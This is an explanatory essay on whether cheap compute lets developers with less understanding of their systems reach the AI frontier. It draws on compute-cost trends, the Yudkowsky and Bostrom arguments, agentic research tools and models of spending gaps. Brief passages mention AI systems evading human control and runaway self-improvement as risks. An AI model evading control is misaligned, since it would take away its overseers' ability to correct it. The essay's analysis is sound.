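# Does cheap compute shift frontier AI toward developers with less understanding of their systems?

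## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the hardware that does it. It is one of the main inputs to modern AI, along with data and skilled people, and its price has fallen over the years. People disagree about how this affects who builds at the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time. Some think cheap compute lets developers reach a given level of ability with less understanding of how their systems work, so the frontier shifts toward developers who understand less. Others think the largest spenders stay at the frontier because the same price cuts help them too. Still others think there is little difference to compare, since no developer understands its systems well.

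Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. "Cheap" can refer to the price of a chip or of a result, and "understanding" covers at least four things, any of which a developer can have without the others.

### Training a neural network

Today's leading models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a network as layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Data goes in, each layer transforms what the layer before it produced, and an answer comes out. In a network for images, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to faces.

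The edge detector emerges from training, without a programmer writing it. The developer feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and has an algorithm adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error. The developer repeats this with new examples billions or trillions of times. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is whatever comes next in it.

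Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, they run enormous amounts of text through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model predicts text well but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training makes it more useful, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, people or programs score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

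Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts both stages, in units of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Where a developer does not publish the total, outsiders can estimate it, and *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) sets out a standard way to do so:

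training compute = (operations per forward pass + operations per backward pass) × number of passes

A forward pass runs one example through the network. A backward pass computes how much each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations, so training on each example takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass alone. If a forward pass takes 100 billion operations and the developer trains on 10 trillion examples, the total is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The formula has no term for the developer's knowledge, which instead affects how much capability those operations yield.

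### Cheaper chips and better methods

A result can become cheaper because the operations cost less or because it needs fewer of them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model both in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *H*(*i*), where *H* depends on the hardware. That budget yields a performance *p* = *A*(*b*), where *A* depends on the methods. So *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)), and an improvement in either function gives more performance for the same money. Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Together, such improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

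Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing performance an average dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. The group took 24 kinds of chip, added up the performance of all the units sold in each quarter to the end of 2025, and divided by what buyers paid. The uncertainty range is 36% to 66% a year. Progress was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Individual chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

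These numbers use the peak speeds in manufacturers' specification sheets, and a real training run may get much less. They also use purchase prices, but some developers rent, and rents can rise for months even while compute gets cheaper over the long run. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, put the hourly rent of the H100, a chip from 2022, at $3.28 in early September 2026. That was up about 22% in a month, apparently because companies could not get enough of the newer chips. Later that autumn, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that rents were falling.

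Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes progress in methods as a shift in the curve of capability against training compute. A better network design or cleaner training data moves the curve to the left, so the same capability needs fewer operations. How fast the curve moves is much less certain than the hardware trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, within a range from no fall at all to fiftyfold. If the sixfold fall is combined with the 49% hardware trend, a training result that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million a year from now, compared with $67 million if methods did not improve.

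That arithmetic applies to a fixed capability, a level of performance that researchers hold constant to track its cost. The frontier moves, and reaching it has become more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are climbing 3.5-fold a year. (The ratio of the two rates, about 1.4, is close to the yearly gain in hardware.) So building the best model gets more expensive each year, even as matching last year's best gets cheaper. The pattern is similar for running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, yet much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came only with models that cost more to run.

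Pilz and colleagues name two consequences of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of capability. The performance effect is that each developer, including the richest, gets more capability for the same money.

### Four kinds of understanding

Theory of the task is knowledge of the domain itself. For a builder putting a stone arch over a river, it is statics, the branch of physics that explains why an arch pushes outward on its banks and how hard. For an AI developer, it might be knowledge of chess strategy, the physics of proteins or the dynamics of the atmosphere.

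Engineering know-how is practical knowledge of how to make something work, whether or not anyone can say why it works. A mason may never have heard of statics and still know how to cut the stones, how long to leave the timber frame under them, and which mortar survives a wet winter. AI developers need a lot of this knowledge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, with engineering covering writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Pilz and colleagues treat compute as the main determinant of capability in their model, but they acknowledge in a footnote that compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs are hard engineering and need talented researchers.

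Knowledge of a model's internals is an account of what a trained network computes and how. For a finished stone bridge, the equivalent is knowing which stones carry the load and how the weight reaches the ground. Knowledge of failures is the ability to say in advance where a system will go wrong. For the bridge, that means knowing how heavy a cart or how high a flood would bring down the arch. A builder could learn some of this from a list of past collapses without knowing any statics, and one who knew statics very well could still forget to consider floods.

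The comparison with masonry fails in one respect, because a mason lays every stone and knows roughly what each one is for, while a developer leaves the weights to the training algorithm. A closer analogy to a neural network is a machine that piles up stones in millions of arrangements, rolls a test cart over each, and keeps the ones that stand. If the machine is cheap enough to run, its owner can get a bridge with hardly any knowledge of statics. But the owner has to know how to operate the machine, which may be harder than masonry. Even then, the owner can list the position of every stone but cannot say which ones matter, and knows about collapse only what the test carts revealed. Developers of real models face both of these limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers still have a poor understanding of models' inner workings. It also describes an "evaluation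 gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

### Training a model and adapting one

"Developer" is also ambiguous. One company may train a model from scratch, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Another may start from an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. It can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as radiological images. A related shortcut is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

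An adapter takes a finished model and extends it. This requires some technical skill and should require some understanding of the model's limits, but nobody involved has to know how to build such a model from scratch. Adapters have a copy of every weight, so they can study the model's internals directly. However, they may not know the model's history, since many developers disclose little about their training data and their tests.

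Growth in the number of developers who adapt existing models is therefore evidence that capability has spread. It is little evidence of whether those developers could have produced that capability themselves, or how much understanding they would have needed to do so. Distillation also requires a stronger model to exist already, so it cannot directly push the frontier forward.

### Four claims inside the question

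The worry that cheap compute shifts the frontier toward developers with less understanding, and that safety suffers for it, contains four claims:

1. Substitution: compute can replace understanding.
2. Entry: lower cost brings in builders who understand less.
3. Frontier: those builders reach the frontier and not only the level behind it.
4. Safety: weaker understanding brings weaker safety practice.

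Any of them can be true while another is false, and they call for different evidence.

A substitution curve shows the combinations of compute and understanding that give the same performance. The substitution claim is that a builder with too little understanding can move along this curve by buying more compute. The best places to test this are fields where some people built systems from expert knowledge, others relied on heavy computation, and everyone accepted the same measure of performance. Chess, Go, protein structure and weather forecasting all qualify to some degree. In each case it matters which kind of understanding the compute replaced, since the stone-piling machine made statics unnecessary but, if anything, made know-how more valuable. Compute and methods also tend to improve at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects, a problem that Ho and colleagues describe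 as common in work on AI progress.

Whether cheap compute brings in less knowledgeable builders depends on who the new builders are, which price data cannot show. When the stone-piling machine becomes affordable, the new owners might be farmers who know nothing about bridges, or they might equally be trained engineers from a poor county who had lacked only the money. Telling the two apart requires knowing who starts training models as costs fall, what experience their staff have and what research they have published, with adapters counted separately.

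The relevant evidence for the frontier claim is a series of rankings showing who had the best model at each date, what it cost, and how far behind the newcomers were. The lag between open-weight models and the leading closed ones is one such measure. The number of developers who reach a fixed capability with little understanding could grow for years without any of them taking the lead. An established developer's understanding might also fail to keep up with its own models as they grow. The frontier would then involve less understanding even though no new developer had reached it, and rankings would not show the change.

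Safety practice means what a developer does to find and limit harm: testing, safeguards, published risk frameworks, incident reports and limits on release. Some of it is public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, though a framework is better evidence of what a company plans than of what it does. Safety practice can also vary separately from understanding. A builder who knows no statics can follow the building code, hire an inspector and post a weight limit, and an expert engineer who is behind schedule can skip the load test. The same report observes that the pace of AI development can push developers to put speed ahead of risk management, and that pressure does not depend on how much they know. If small developers test less than large ones, the cause could be money, haste or the law where they operate.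 Attributing the difference to understanding would require comparing developers with similar funding, time pressure and legal obligations.

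## The argument that cheaper compute lowers the understanding needed

The idea that compute can substitute for understanding is older than today's language models. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that the minimum understanding researchers need to build AI falls as hardware improves. The chapter suggests asking how much researchers must understand instead of how much hardware AI requires, a common question that treated the hardware threshold as fixed.

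The chapter is about general AI, a machine that can reason across many subjects. In it, "understanding" means a deep grasp of how thinking works, which is theory of the task because the task is thinking.

### Evolution as the extreme case

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, through an enormous number of trials. Genes mutated at random, and the ones that helped their carriers survive and reproduce became more common. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites an estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before humans appeared. The number needed could be far higher, because people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, no matter how many planets it failed on.

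This shows that a builder with enough computation needs no understanding, but not that any builder could obtain that much. Genetic algorithms, which imitate mutation and selection in software, can design a radio antenna, but in 2013 Yudkowsky judged them nowhere near designing a brain like a spider's. Human engineers, at the other extreme, beat natural selection at many particular jobs in a tiny fraction of the time. Wheeled vehicles, for example, outrun cheetahs. Nobody has tried some of the combinations of understanding and computation in between, such as a search that is smarter than evolution and less smart than a computer scientist but tries far more designs than a computer scientist could. Yudkowsky thought it much less than 50% likely that the next such combination would set off runaway self-improvement, but much more likely that one of them eventually would.

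In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that more compute makes it easier to combine poorly understood techniques until something works, but he saw no obvious reason why more compute would help give the result good goals. He illustrated the difference with a story that he admitted may be apocryphal. The US Army trained a neural network on 50 photos of tanks hidden among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. The network then correctly sorted another 100 photos that the researchers had kept back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Failures of this kind are common enough to be a serious concern for anyone who trains a network.

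On this view, succeeding at AI but failing at safety would be a disaster, and cheaper compute makes that easier. Failing at both or succeeding at both would be acceptable. Yudkowsky did not expect controls on supercomputers to help for long, because ordinary computers soon become as powerful.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument further in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, more hardware means that builders need less understanding and are more likely to use brute force, which means generating many candidates, testing them and discarding the failures. Bostrom suspects that such methods lead to messier designs that are harder to control. Cheap hardware also gives small projects a better chance, because a large project gains less from being able to afford bigger computers. This adds to the danger if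 small projects care less about safety. This last step is the weakest, since a small team can be careful, and the large project can also buy more of the cheaper chips.

Bostrom also sees a benefit in cheap hardware, which made the internet possible and so helped people who work on AI safety, but he thinks hardware is probably already good enough for that purpose. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the guide, replies that people could have made the same judgement about all kinds of progress throughout history, and been wrong.

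### The bitter lesson

While Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote mostly about machines that did not yet exist, the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew on 70 years of AI research. He concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

Part of the explanation is that the available compute hardly changes during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. But over a longer period compute gets much cheaper, and systems built this way are often too complicated to take advantage of the extra compute.

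One of Sutton's examples is speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants' systems had built-in knowledge of words, phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a chain of probabilities and need much more computation, and these statistical methods won. Deep learning later improved on them with even less built-in knowledge, more computation and huge training sets. Sutton describes a similar pattern in chess and Go, and in computer vision, where researchers stopped using hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

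Sutton chose these examples knowing how they had turned out, and gives no figures for how much knowledge or compute each system used. The examples also concern only knowledge of the task itself. Researchers still had to work out how to apply hidden Markov models to speech, and the vision networks Sutton describes rely on convolution, which looks for the same pattern at every position in a picture. Sutton doesn't object to that kind of knowledge. He wants researchers to build in methods of discovery rather than what people have already discovered.

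Sutton argues in the essay that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He was not writing about safety, but if he is right, builders who follow his advice will get systems that work but that they cannot easily explain, which is what Yudkowsky feared.

### The substitution curve

*Superintelligence 27* represents the tradeoff between hardware and software as a set of curves, each joining the combinations that would play Go equally well. The substitution curve does the same for compute and understanding, with compute on the horizontal axis and understanding on the vertical axis. For a fixed capability, the curve slopes down from the upper left, where a builder with little compute needs a great deal of understanding. Natural selection is at the far right, on or very near the horizontal axis, because it used a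 vast amount of compute with little or no understanding. Curves for higher capabilities are further from the origin.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a builder reaches some fixed capability when its researcher-years multiplied by its units of compute equal 400. Researcher-years are a crude stand-in for understanding, but they have a price. A researcher-year and a unit of compute each cost $1 million at first, and then the price of a unit of compute drops to $250,000.

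| Researcher-years | Units of compute | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | $50 million | $42.5 million |
| 20 | 20 | $40 million | $25 million |
| 10 | 40 | $50 million | $20 million |
| 5 | 80 | $85 million | $25 million |

When the price of compute falls fourfold, the cheapest mix shifts from 20 researcher-years and 20 units of compute to 10 and 40, which halves both the builder's bill and its research staff. If a researcher-year costs *w* and a unit of compute costs *r*, the cheapest number of researcher-years is √(400*r*/*w*). If the compute a dollar buys grows by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimated for AI chips, a fourfold price drop takes about three and a half years.

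Yudkowsky's minimum is the least understanding with which a given builder can succeed at all. A builder that can spend only $5 million on compute could buy 5 units at the old price and would need 80 researcher-years to succeed. At the new price, it could buy 20 units and would need only 20 researcher-years. The minimum therefore falls by three quarters, while the researcher-years used in the cheapest mix fall by only half.

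This argument depends on the shape of the curve. If compute and understanding work only in fixed proportions, as each lorry needs one driver, then cheaper compute saves money but doesn't reduce the understanding needed. The curve might also slope at first and then flatten. If it flattened at 15 researcher-years, the builder in the table would still need that much however much compute it used.

### Buying know-how with compute

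The builders in Sutton's examples still needed engineering know-how, but AI agents may now be changing that. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again. Agents run on chips, so a developer who relies on one is using compute in place of know-how.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released a small example called autoresearch in 2026. According to his description, quoted in the project overview *karpathy/autoresearch*, an AI agent gets a small language model's training code, changes something, trains for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats, overnight if needed. This is close to the generate-and-discard search that Bostrom had in mind, except that the agent makes educated guesses, while evolution uses random mutations. According to Noqta's *Andrej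 Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch*, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lutke, left it running overnight and reported a 19% better validation score on a custom model. Simon Willison describes how Lutke also used a variant to speed up ordinary software, saving 93 changes from around 120 automated experiments. These projects are modest, and an expert designed the loop.

The evidence about people without technical training is better. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets doctors order medical-imaging models in plain language, for example a tool that finds fractures in wrist X-rays. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, turns the request into a specification for the doctor to check and writes a first working model. It then makes up to 30 attempts to improve the model, each with one change and half an hour on two chips. It keeps a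 change only if the model's score on validation images goes up. All 30 attempts would take about 30 chip-hours, which would cost less than $100 even at $3.28 an hour, the September 2026 rent for the faster H100. That excludes the cost of running the agent.

The models improved a great deal. The first version of a model for telling melanoma from harmless moles caught 60% of the melanomas, and the last version caught 91%. Both were tested on images the agent never saw, with the threshold set so that the model correctly cleared 80% of the moles. In a wrist-fracture task, only 5% of the training images had boxes marking the break. Without being told how to deal with this, the agent used an earlier version of its own detector to draw boxes on the other fracture images, then trained on the ones where the detector was confident. A clinician would once have needed an engineer for this kind of technique.

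But people supplied some of the know-how. The researchers wrote the rules for splitting the data, running experiments and choosing between models, and gave the agent written advice from AI experts on how to interpret requests.

The clinicians also knew things that the agent needed. One request concerned pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. A drain in an X-ray is therefore a strong clue that the patient has the condition, and a model can score well by looking for drains, as the network in the tank story did by looking for clouds. Such a model would do worst on untreated patients, who need it most. A clinician anticipated this problem and asked for a model that depended less on drains. The agent trained a separate drain detector and used its output to correct the main model's training. A measure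 of the model's dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. On drain-free images from a hospital in Nagoya, the chance that the model would rank a patient with pneumothorax above one without it rose from 70% to 90%.

The agent supplied most of the engineering know-how, while the clinician understood the task and knew about one important failure. Of six clinicians who tried the system, three wanted extensive outside testing before anyone used such models on patients. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the system with an ordinary development team, so nobody knows how much expert engineers would have added.

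Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much larger dataset, about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of those about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%, counting only successes with hard evidence such as passing tests. Knowledge of the problem made more difference than having a software job. Across all sessions, users who seemed to be novices at the task succeeded 15% of the time, and those at an intermediate level or above 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% of other users. These figures come from the company that sells the tool, and an AI model rated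 both the expertise and the success. They also cover all kinds of work, and training a model may be harder than most of it.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reported a different result from a small industrial case study, in which experience with AI mattered more than experience in robotics. The engineers handed even trivial changes to the agent, which slowed them down, and a short introduction to the tool was not enough to teach them better habits. Using an agent well is also a skill, though perhaps an easier one to learn than training a neural network.

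For research at the frontier, compute has so far replaced only part of what researchers know. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better AI finds better training methods, which in turn produce better AI. They ask when this loop could keep speeding up progress with no additional researchers or training compute. Their condition is:

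(effect of past progress on further progress) + (effect of AI capability on research × effect of better methods on AI capability) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The left-hand term is usually below 1, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so AI's help with research has to make up the difference. By their estimate, it would if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since coding agents arrived is around 9%, and it has been rising. Human labour could remain a bottleneck if agents lack "taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Experiments could also be a bottleneck, because they need compute however clever the agent is. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation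 Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case in which AI does automate AI research and could then improve quickly through better software on existing chips. A developer in that position could use compute to get nearly all of its know-how.

### From a lower minimum to greater danger

Even if compute can replace know-how, this increases danger only if builders give up the kind of understanding that keeps a system safe. In the hospital study, they did not. The clinicians lacked engineering know-how, but an engineer with no medical knowledge could easily have missed the failure that mattered most. If someone who knew neither medicine nor engineering had used the same tools, the model might have kept detecting drains while scoring well on validation.

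The argument also assumes that compute gets cheaper relative to understanding, but AI may be making understanding cheaper too. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) collects software developers' accounts of what AI lets them do. One participant used to spend days on documents, code and handover sessions before starting on a project, and now finds the important parts quickly. Others learn faster outside their own field. Suppose, in the invented example, that AI lets a researcher do in three months what used to take a year. Understanding then also costs a quarter of what it did, and the cheapest mix goes back to 20 and 20, now for $10 million, so the builder needs as much understanding as before compute got cheaper.

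This is a good objection, but the evidence for it is developers' own impressions. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* also cites earlier warnings that AI can let developers produce code they do not understand. AI makes it easier both to learn how something works and to skip learning it, and a developer with a deadline may well skip it.

It is also unclear what counts as the builder's understanding when an agent does the work. The agent in the hospital study did some of what an expert colleague would. When a clinician asked it to outline the heart's chambers on chest X-rays, it explained that these images hardly show them and suggested outlining the whole heart instead. But a clinician, not the agent, pointed out the problem with the drains. A builder who relies on an agent's expertise benefits from whatever the agent notices, but may be unable to tell what it has missed.

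Finally, leading developers may keep more understanding than the new, lower minimum requires. When the price drops, the team in the table that began with 20 researcher-years and $20 million of compute could let half its researchers go. It could also keep them all and spend the same $20 million on 80 units of compute. The product of researcher-years and compute units would then be 1,600, compared with the 400 that the old capability required. A rival with 10 researcher-years could make up for its lesser understanding only by buying 160 units for $40 million, twice what the first team spends.

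Yudkowsky expected several groups to make a tremendous effort to build general AI, and one of them to succeed soon after success became possible at all. If so, the first to succeed will probably understand more than most, and builders who understand less will follow once the same result is cheaper. Defenders of the argument can reply that a dangerous capability is still dangerous when a careless builder gets it three years late. That may well be true, but it concerns developers behind the frontier.

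## The argument that the frontier stays with the largest spenders

When compute gets cheaper, it gets cheaper for rich developers too. If they spend what they save on more compute, falling costs let more developers match last year's best model, but the next one still comes from whoever spends most.

### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues base the argument on their equation for compute and performance, which in their own notation is:

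p = f_a(f_h(i))

As before, *i* is the money spent. The function f_h (earlier called *H*) turns that money into operations, and f_a (earlier called *A*) turns operations into performance, measured directly, for example by accuracy on test images. The approach comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to training data instead of compute.

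Both functions rise with their input, since more money buys more operations and more operations give better performance. Both also improve over time. If f_c stands for the two steps together, then for any budget *i*:

f_c(*i*) next year > f_c(*i*) this year

That inequality is the performance effect, and the access effect follows from it. Suppose a developer needs $100 million to reach some level of performance this year. Next year the same sum will take it past that level, so it will be able to reach that level for less.

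If all developers have the same f_c, and it rises with spending, then their ranking doesn't change however far costs fall, and the one that spends the most has the best model every year.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a middling company and an individual, who all want Capability X. Suppose, using invented numbers, that X would cost $10 billion to train today and that the cost falls tenfold a year (the real fall is probably slower). The large investor (with $1 billion to spend) gets X after one year, the company (with $10 million) after three, and the individual (with $10,000) after six. By the time the company has X, the large investor's $1 billion buys 100 times what X requires, and the investor has probably moved on to capabilities that nobody else can afford.

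X might be a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to design a biological weapon or evading human control. Such abilities probably need high performance, so Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to encounter most of them first. In the invented example, the large investor then has two years before the middling company can train a model with the same ability. Governments could use that time to require tests, share the results and prepare defences. The leader's better models might also help by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, because even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

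Dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the largest developers' models, but not always. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took, and specialised biological models of that size could be dangerous without being expensive. A large developer may also fail to notice what its model can do until the public has it. And if a leading developer finds that it cannot control a model and withholds it, falling costs will eventually let someone less cautious train a similar one. A collective pause would be easiest to agree on early, while only a few developers are able to break it.

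### What widens the lead

In the basic version of the argument, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. They then drop these assumptions one at a time. Dropping the first two strengthens the leaders' position.

Budgets have grown enormously. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts current frontier training runs at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending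 has grown threefold a year. A small developer whose budget stays the same gets only the shared gains, while a leader gets those gains multiplied by its own growth in spending.

But a company's compute bill doesn't measure the size of its training runs. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He said many recent gains came from better algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, took it as bad news for any plan to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since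 McCandlish said only "most". Even so, if a frontier model takes less compute than outsiders thought, developers are held back less by the cost of training and more by not knowing the methods.

The leaders increasingly keep those methods to themselves. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also concludes that part of the gain in efficiency is proprietary, so capabilities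 may spread more slowly than people often assume. These proprietary methods give each developer its own f_a in the equation. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips and probably pay less to use them than their customers do, which gives them a better f_h.

Leaders could also use their best models to improve their methods faster, as Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote. There is now some evidence of faster development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. That doesn't show that Anthropic's lead is growing, because its rivals may have sped up just as much.

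Even a method that everyone knows can help the largest developers most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little or even harm performance in small training runs and become more valuable as compute grows. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who could afford only the smaller run would have got about a quarter of the benefit from the same published idea.

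### What narrows it

The third assumption, that developers can use only what they train, makes the leaders' position look stronger than it is. When Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023, people who could never have paid for the training run could get the result. Nobody can undo such a release, and the original developer can't impose safeguards on the copies. Theft of the weights by a competitor or a government would have much the same effect. With a paid service, customers can use the model while its developer keeps control of it. In all these cases, though, access alone lets a developer match the existing model but not surpass it.

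A ceiling on performance helps small developers more directly. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and a richer developer can do little to improve on that. Sometimes a system can still improve, but the improvement is useless. For example, a voice control that only has to recognise 20 commands gains nothing from recognising rare words better. The performance effect fades near a ceiling like this, but the access effect doesn't, so other developers gradually reach it too. Diminishing returns have a similar effect even where there is no obvious ceiling.

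A leading company can lose its performance advantage and still dominate the market. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, and a customer who uses all three has a reason to stay even if another chatbot is just as good. A tiny advantage can also be worth a great deal in some markets, such as share trading, where the fastest trader takes the profit.

### How small budgets could catch up

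Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns are strong enough to close most of the performance gap between the leader and a small developer, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially and the small developer's never grows.

Their measure is loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the lower the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, the higher its loss. Experiments with models of different sizes suggest that loss falls with training compute *C* roughly as follows:

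L = A·C^(−α) + L₀

*A* is now a constant. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Gundlach and colleagues use an exponent α of 0.155, which means that ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above L₀. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what remains, a smaller amount.

*C* here is effective compute, which counts a better method as if it were extra operations. Both developers start with C₀. The small developer's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, thanks to better chips and methods that everyone shares. The leader's grows by *g* times *k*, where *k* is the growth in its spending. After *t* years the difference between their losses is:

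loss gap = A(gᵗC₀)^(−α) − A((kg)ᵗC₀)^(−α)

L₀ is the same for both and cancels out. Gundlach and colleagues put *g* at about 3.9 and *k* at about 3.6. With rounder numbers (A = C₀ = 1, α = 0.15, *g* = 4 and *k* = 3) the gap is 4^(−0.15t) − 12^(−0.15t), and it develops like this:

| Years | Small developer's loss above L₀ | Leader's loss above L₀ | Loss gap | Leader's compute ÷ small developer's |
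|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.812 | 0.689 | 0.12 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 0.483 | 0.271 | 0.21 | 47 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 59,000 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 3.5 billion |

The leader's advantage in loss grows at first, but after about three and a half years the leader has so little loss left to remove that the small developer starts to catch up. Meanwhile, the ratio of the leader's compute to the small developer's keeps growing indefinitely, by a factor of ten roughly every two years.

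Setting the derivative of the loss gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(kg) / ln(g)] / (α ln k)

Neither *A* nor C₀ appears in the formula for when the peak occurs, so the size of the starting budget doesn't affect the timing, but α affects it a lot. Using an older estimate of α, 0.057, moves Gundlach and colleagues' peak from a little over three years to about ten.

The paper calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to read to tell which of two models predicts it better. The text is counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. With a 5% chance of error, the observer needs about 2.65 divided by the loss gap. In the example, that is 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak, 26 after ten years and about 176 after twenty, so the models become harder to tell apart, at least on ordinary text.

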